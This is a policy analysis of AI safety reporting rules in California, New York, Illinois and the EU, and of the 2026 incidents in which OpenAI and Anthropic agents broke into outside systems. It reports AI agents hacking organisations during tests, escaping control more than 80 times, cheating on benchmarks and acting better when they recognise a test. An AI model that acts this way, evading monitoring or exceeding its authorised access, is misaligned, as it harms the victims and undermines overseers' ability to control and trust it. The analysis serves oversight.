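Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, controls what it publishes, and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks. It sells pre-release testing to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Nvidia's poor result suggests that Gray Swan didn't favour it because of the partnership. Gray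 Swan also publishes the underlying results, so others can check for favouritism.

A cheating rate from a test also doesn't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work. Gray Swan warns that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate adds up. At a rate of 0.8%, 10 million chances would produce 80,000 cases of cheating, but outsiders don't know how many chances there are. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better than usual in tests.

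Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public disclosure can't replace such access, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors get secure access to non-public information and check developers' claims against it.

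Early access to a model doesn't reveal how a company uses it internally. An outsider also needs the company's internal records to find out how many hours its agents run, which systems they can change, and how often staff check their work.

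## What do California, New York and Illinois require, and how often?

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and from owners of very large computing clusters. A company that had reported such work and later had none would have had to file a report confirming that. The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department never finalized the rule.

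California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report on internal use of their models every three months, though they can choose another schedule. The public can't read these reports. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's requirement applies so far.

### Where "trust but verify" came from

SB 53 follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani and colleagues wrote for a state working group and published in June 2025. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they would decide how to manage their models' risks and disclose the evidence, and government bodies would check their claims. Legislators cited the report in the act's findings. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

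The California Legislature explained in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) why it didn't leave disclosure to the companies. It credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks normal in the industry, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", though the act standardises very little of the reporting it requires.

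Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers at the Carnegie Endowment see SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act before they understand AI's risks, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so its success depends on how useful that evidence is. Some people who worked on the approach have since moved to organisations it affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both the California and Carnegie reports, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

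### What California requires

SB 53 imposes some duties on every company with a model above its 10^26 threshold, even if the model is still in training. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year, publish material changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
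| Release report: basic facts | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, with redactions |
| Release report: risk assessments | Large developers | By the same date | The public, with redactions |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Officials |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Officials with a specific need to know |

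If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers must review their frameworks every year, but they have to publish a new version only if they make a material change. If a developer changes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it completed the review.

A smaller frontier developer's release report needs only seven basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include test results. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all of this in a system card, so companies that already published detailed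 cards didn't need a new kind of document.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. But the act gives officials no routine right to inspect that information, which makes the disclosures harder to verify.

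The duty to report incidents is narrow. An event is a critical safety incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
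- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer therefore wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone was hurt or the event fitted another description. Only the fourth description covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the act didn't cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident. Newsom recommended wider incident reporting in November, but Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the proposals aren't law yet.

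The same act defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in its section on whistleblowers. This broader definition includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage, and it applies to all foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. It determines which employees get protection, not what companies must report.

Large developers that break these rules face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, although a company that missed several reports could face several penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

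### The quarterly summaries

The summary of internal-use risk assessments is the only document that companies must send to California at regular intervals. Outsiders have very little information about internal use, so the summary could be the most valuable report the act requires. But the act leaves its timing and contents largely to the company.

A developer can replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The act doesn't define "reasonable" or require the Office to approve the schedule. Suppose two companies give AI agents more control over their internal systems in January and assess the risks that month. If one reports quarterly and the other reports every December, the Office hears about the first company's change by the end of March and the second's nine months later. Whether the annual schedule is legal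 depends on whether a court would find it reasonable.

The act also has no clear equivalent of the nil return in the 2024 federal proposal. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that carried out no assessment could argue that it had nothing to send. Its safety framework may prevent this, because a large developer must describe there how it assesses internal-use risks and then follow that description. The company would be committed to having something to report if its framework requires an assessment every quarter, but not if it requires assessments only "when appropriate".

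The act specifies four items for an incident report but none for the summaries. Cal OES's public page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists the summaries among the reports the portal accepts but provides no template. One company could describe the access its agents have and how often its monitors stopped them, while another could write a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. Officials would learn something about each company but couldn't compare the two or add up their figures.

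Few people can read the summaries. They are exempt from public records requests, and the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act expressly lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Legislators may therefore have to decide how to regulate internal use without seeing the evidence the Office collects about it.

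Lawmakers justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a strong reason to withhold a description of a flaw in a company's monitoring, but it hardly applies to the number of companies that filed a summary on time, which the act does not require the Office to publish either.

For now, the public can learn more about internal use from Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports than from the summaries California requires. Officials may know more than the public, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

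John Bailey defends the general approach in AEI's October 2026 comparison of the three state laws, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing detailed safety methods into law, but a less convincing defence of reports with no set format, because a state can ask every company for the same dates and counts without telling any of them how to make its models safe.

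### What California's first combined report will cover

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report, beginning on 1 January 2027. The report only has to contain "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that the Office has reviewed since its previous report, so it does not have to include the quarterly summaries.

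The first report is due on 1 January 2027 and has not yet been filed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of reports that state agencies owe. The act requires the Office to send the report to the legislature and the governor. It doesn't separately require publication, but the state's list has a space for a link to each report.

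Two other reports are due at about the same time. The Attorney General must summarise reports from whistleblowers, also in anonymised and aggregated form, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the act covers. If a developer and an employee both report the same incident, it could appear in both the Office's and the Attorney General's totals, so adding the totals together could count it twice.

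Readers will need to interpret the number of incidents in the Office's report carefully. The Office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public, so a single total could combine the two. The total also depends on how quickly the Office reviews reports, because it covers only the incidents the Office has reviewed. The act doesn't require the Office to state how many companies the law covers or how much they used their models, so readers may not be able to calculate an incident rate.

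A total of zero could mean that no serious incident took place, that incidents fell outside the narrow definition, or that developers missed them. The Office could reduce this doubt by publishing how many reports it received, how many companies sent them, and how many of the reports it judged to involve critical safety incidents.

Anonymity will also be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. People in the industry may be able to identify a company from the description of an unusual incident, even if the company isn't named. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may therefore publish little more than totals by category, from which the legislature could learn what kinds of events happened but not why.

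California's coverage could shrink in later years. The Office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting and let developers follow that instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. If developers switched, the state's total could fall, and readers might mistake the drop for an improvement in AI safety.

### How New York and Illinois differ

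New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording similar to California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final version uses California's definition instead.

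Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Trigger for a report | Model release, critical safety incident | Model release, critical safety incident | Model release, critical safety incident |
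| Interval for regular reports | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State regulator can write detailed rules | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, and the Attorney General for incidents |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
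| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or possibly $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| First aggregated report | Due 1 January 2027 | After reporting begins in 2027 | Due 1 January 2029 |

Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in New York or California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a yearly independent audit with a published report in New York's law, so that requirement must have been removed from the final version. California's legislators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from a draft of SB 53.

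Sources differ on New York's maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that the cap rises to $3 million for later violations.

New York differs from California mainly in the power of its regulator. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The department could use that authority to introduce the common formats that California's act lacks, without new legislation.

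Illinois gives its agency more control over the schedule of the quarterly summaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer can replace the three-month interval only with a reasonable schedule that the agency has agreed to. The agency could insist that every company use the same dates, so that all the summaries cover the same period. The summaries are confidential, as in California. They start in January 2028, according to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a timeline by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

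The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed would also require each large frontier developer to file a yearly statement identifying itself and its main owners. The agency would publish a list of the companies that have filed, which SB 53 does not provide for. The list would give the public a better idea of which companies are covered, and readers could compare it with the release reports and frameworks on companies' websites to see which companies are missing.

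The Senate's version would require large developers to publish the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format. This would make the summaries easier to collect but not necessarily easier to compare, because companies could still use different tests and scales.

### What an auditor would check in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Senate's version, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying or require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

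The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Outsiders could read these documents, whereas the audits in the White House Accord go only to a committee of the company's own board.

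The audit mainly checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework required. It doesn't independently establish that a model is safe. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made demanding promises and broke one.

In the Senate's version, the required audit also doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the law. It covers the section on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor may find signs of an unreported incident while assessing a company's internal controls, but the law wouldn't require the auditor to look for one. This is a serious gap for anyone relying on the state's incident totals, because missing reports are the main reason such totals can be too low.

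### Can readers add up the three states' figures?

The three laws are similar enough that they could become a "de facto" national standard, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). CSIS also sees signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Because the laws are similar, developers can reuse much of the work they do for one state in the others.

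Because the laws are similar, a developer may have to report one serious incident in each state, and readers of the states' annual reports could count it three times. To prevent this, the states would have to compare their files and publish a figure without duplicates.

California and Illinois could include the same incident in reports for different years because their deadlines differ. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The Illinois Senate's version gives it 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company discovered an incident on 25 December and had clear evidence that day, its report would be due in Illinois on 28 December and in California on 9 January.

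Illinois's annual report may eventually be more informative than California's. The Senate's version requires it to cover incidents, other information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any recommended changes to the law. The agency could therefore include overall findings from the quarterly summaries, as long as it didn't reveal protected information. But the first report isn't due until January 2029, and the models it describes will probably be out of date by then.

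### Does 10^26 still identify the frontier?

All three laws depend on the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Many took considerably fewer, according to the passage that backslashN quotes.

Most reporting duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier models, so Anthropic has to publish release reports only for models above the threshold. The system cards for most of its 2026 models were therefore voluntary, even though the law was in force. The quarterly summaries also need to cover only internal use of frontier models.

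Kaplan's figure doesn't show which models the law covers. Someone replying to backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 operations, while several earlier Opus models took less. If that is right, the law covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses others that were near the frontier when they came out.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could have an equally capable successor in three years that takes 1.25 × 10^25. The law would cover the first model but not the second, although they pose similar risks.

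IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish expects the company's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. A company's support for a rule that would cover more of its own models is worth taking seriously. But Anthropic already publishes system cards for models below the current threshold, so the added duty might create less work for it than for a company that publishes little.

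David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his warning that it could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded companies an advantage. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. This weakens Sacks's claim about compute.

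Lowering the threshold for every frontier developer would require more small companies to publish basic release reports and report incidents. Legislators could avoid adding duties for small companies by lowering it only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, but the change could then miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Pretraining loss also has problems as a measure of a model. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits to AI development based partly on this measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used in response to show the measure's shortcomings, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

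| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after the first stage of training. A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's argument is about limits on development, but a law that used loss to decide who must report would have the same problem. SB 53's compute threshold is better in this respect because it counts reinforcement learning, although it still measures the compute used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities.

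Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after all training ends, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what lawmakers care about. But a company can't know its model's final test scores when training begins, so it might not know in advance whether it will have to comply.

California's Department of Technology must complete its first review of SB 53's compute threshold, 10^26 operations, by 1 January 2027. The act requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but outsiders usually can't verify it because companies keep their figures secret. Outsiders can verify capability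 scores for public models, but not for models that companies use only internally. A law could cover any large developer whose model passes either a compute threshold or a capability threshold, which would include capable models trained with less compute while still giving most companies advance notice. The department can only recommend such a change, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 operations until legislators amend the act.

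## How does the EU combine a legal duty with a voluntary code?

The EU makes disclosure mandatory in its AI Act but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code agree to send specific documents by set deadlines to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must convince the Commission that they meet them by other means. The AI Office can therefore collect far more detail than California's law requires, though the public sees little of it.

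### The law and the code

The Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. All of them must document certain information for authorities or for businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

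Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU's rules can cover powerful models that SB 53 does not cover.

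The Act describes these duties only briefly. For example, Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The code fills in such details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the code's opening section says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, regulators will assume that a company complies if it meets European harmonised standards, which are separate from the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of following the code when it calls it a "presumption of conformity".

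### Who signed, and what the others must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must submit the same safety reports as the others but find another way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused to sign and hadn't changed its position by the end of July 2026.

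The list used to be longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. At least one company, Accexible, was on the Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September, and the Commission's page gives no reason. The number of signatures is a poor measure of coverage because many signatories are small companies that don't train the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

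A company that hasn't signed the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, which hasn't signed, still has to evaluate any systemic-risk model it provides in the EU and report serious incidents, but the code's deadlines and list of contents don't bind it. A signatory has to report a serious cyberattack within five days, while Meta could take ten and argue that this was "without undue delay".

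### What a signatory sends to the AI Office

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out three main documents and a regular interval for each. However, the interval for incident reports applies only while an incident is unresolved, and the other two have gaps.

| Document | First due | Later versions | Fixed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before a model's release | Updates within five business days of approval | Review at least every 12 months |
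| Model report | By the model's release | When the case for the model's safety weakens | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Serious incident report | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | Final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Every four weeks, but only while the incident is unresolved |

The company sends the Office its framework without redactions. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add as risk rises. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. Officials who read several frameworks together could learn early when the industry expects more dangerous models.

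In the yearly review, the company checks whether its framework is still adequate and records any breaches of it. The code requires the company to send the Office any updated framework, but not the review. If the company finds a breach but sees no need to change the framework, the Office may not hear about the breach unless it asks.

The model report is a release report, but its contents must be much more specific than SB 53 requires. The company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must provide all test results that bear on systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The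 company can submit the report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company has already sent its reasons for going ahead.

Companies must update the report if something seriously undermines their safety reasoning, such as an incident, access to new tools or a better way of testing. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

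The six-month minimum applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. It doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being about as safe as one already shown to be safe. A company that relies on an exception doesn't have to file a report saying so, so a missing update could mean that nothing changed or that the company missed its deadline. A company that replaces its best model every four months may rarely reach the six-month mark, in which case its reports will mostly follow its releases.

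### Incident deadlines and follow-ups

The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns its model was involved. The company must also report if it has good reason to suspect its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
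| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and the company's recommendations to authorities. The final report adds the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses. Unlike California, the EU expects a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

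Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, reports on the last permitted day, and resolves the incident on 20 May. It would file four reports on this one incident, with the first due on 6 March, follow-ups due on 3 April and 1 May, and the final report due by 19 July. The code also allows companies to combine several similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports could be higher or lower than the number of incidents.

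The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and its fields match the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm article, says one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. Without that field, officials would have to match reports on the same incident by hand before counting incidents.

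### Who can read the reports

The AI Office receives all three documents, and incident reports also go to national authorities where relevant. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code does not require them to publish incident reports. The summary of training content is the one document that every provider must publish, whether or not its models pose systemic risk.

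Neither Article 55 nor the safety chapter requires the Office to publish a combined report, so the EU's rules for these reports have no equivalent of California's annual report on incidents. Article 55 places the information companies submit under the Act's confidentiality rules but doesn't address anonymised totals. A yearly count of incidents by type of harm would reveal much less than the reports themselves, so the Office could reasonably publish one. The drafters urged the Office to draw on its "unique information" in international discussions while respecting trade secrets, which would help other governments more than the public.

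### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. Six days before it gained those powers, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on time, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), though models released before August 2025 have a transition period.

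Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, the weekend when the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, posted about them on LinkedIn. Some requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Others concerned copyright and training data.

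Even the number of requests is uncertain. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, says Virkkunen put the number of companies at about 10 for the safety requests and about 20 for the copyright requests. Those figures roughly fit the Commission's 1 September total of more than 30 companies, reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). But Mondaq reports more than 30 copyright requests alone. The Commission didn't publish the recipients' names, so outsiders can't count them.

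The requests followed two incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is an early sign that legal powers can get officials more information than companies volunteer. The Commission hasn't published the answers, so the public can't tell how much new information the requests produced.

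### Coverage

The legal duty gives the EU wider coverage than any of the voluntary arrangements. It applies to Meta even though Meta refused to sign the code, and Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among those that received requests. None of these companies can opt out of the duty, whereas they can decline to complete the OECD's form.

The threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover too many models. The Act is meant to single out the most advanced models, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds will pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, consider measures of capability, or give companies a quick way to show that a model isn't among the most advanced.

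Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because the model report is due when a model goes on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can count as having put a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are excepted, unless they are models with systemic risk. The position of models still in testing is less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

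### Can officials compare the reports and add them up?

Signatories' model reports cover the same topics, so officials can find the same kind of information in each one. But companies set their own risk levels and choose many of their own tests, so two companies can both conclude that a model's risk is acceptable while using different standards. Their updates also cover different periods, because each company's six-month period depends on when it released its model.

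The Office may be able to solve part of this problem by running the same tests on every model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for that purpose, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a news report from the German trade publication etailment.

Officials can count incidents after removing duplicates, but they would have more trouble calculating a rate. The code doesn't list hours of agent use, or any other measure of exposure, among the contents of an incident report, and the model report covers how people use the model but not how much. Companies that had no incidents don't have to report that either, so a lack of reports is as hard to interpret as it is in California.

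### Can officials check what companies tell them?

The five random samples in the model report give officials some raw evidence to check against a company's account, but five is very few. If a model behaves deceptively in 10% of runs, there is about a 59% chance that five random samples will include none of those runs. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should do so routinely for the most important tests.

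The Commission can also evaluate models itself if a company's answers are inadequate, and fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026), and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. No US state has comparable means of checking what developers report, apart from the planned auditor in Illinois.

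The Office needs enough experts to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them worked on safety, the total would be 78. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. Virkkunen acknowledged that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and the Office sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should assess them.

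## What did the incidents of 2026 show about each kind of reporting?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The public learned about these events from a victim, outside researchers and the companies' voluntary disclosures. California's SB 53 probably didn't require either company to report them. The largest tally, more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, became public only when California's attorney general sued the company in November.

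### Who disclosed what, and when

| Date | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into its systems | Its own security monitoring |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had carried out the attack | An internal alert on 19 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | OpenAI's disclosure |
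| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research | Detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's promise of a full review |
| 4 September | Outside researchers | OpenAI's agents had written thousands of posts on a wiki | Their own investigation |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents over 80 times | A state investigation |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within a week of the attack. By then, the company had found that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had also reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on.

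Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The first post described a single incident. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" the next day, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI had said from the start that it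 would share more after its investigation, so it's hard to know how much difference the pressure made.

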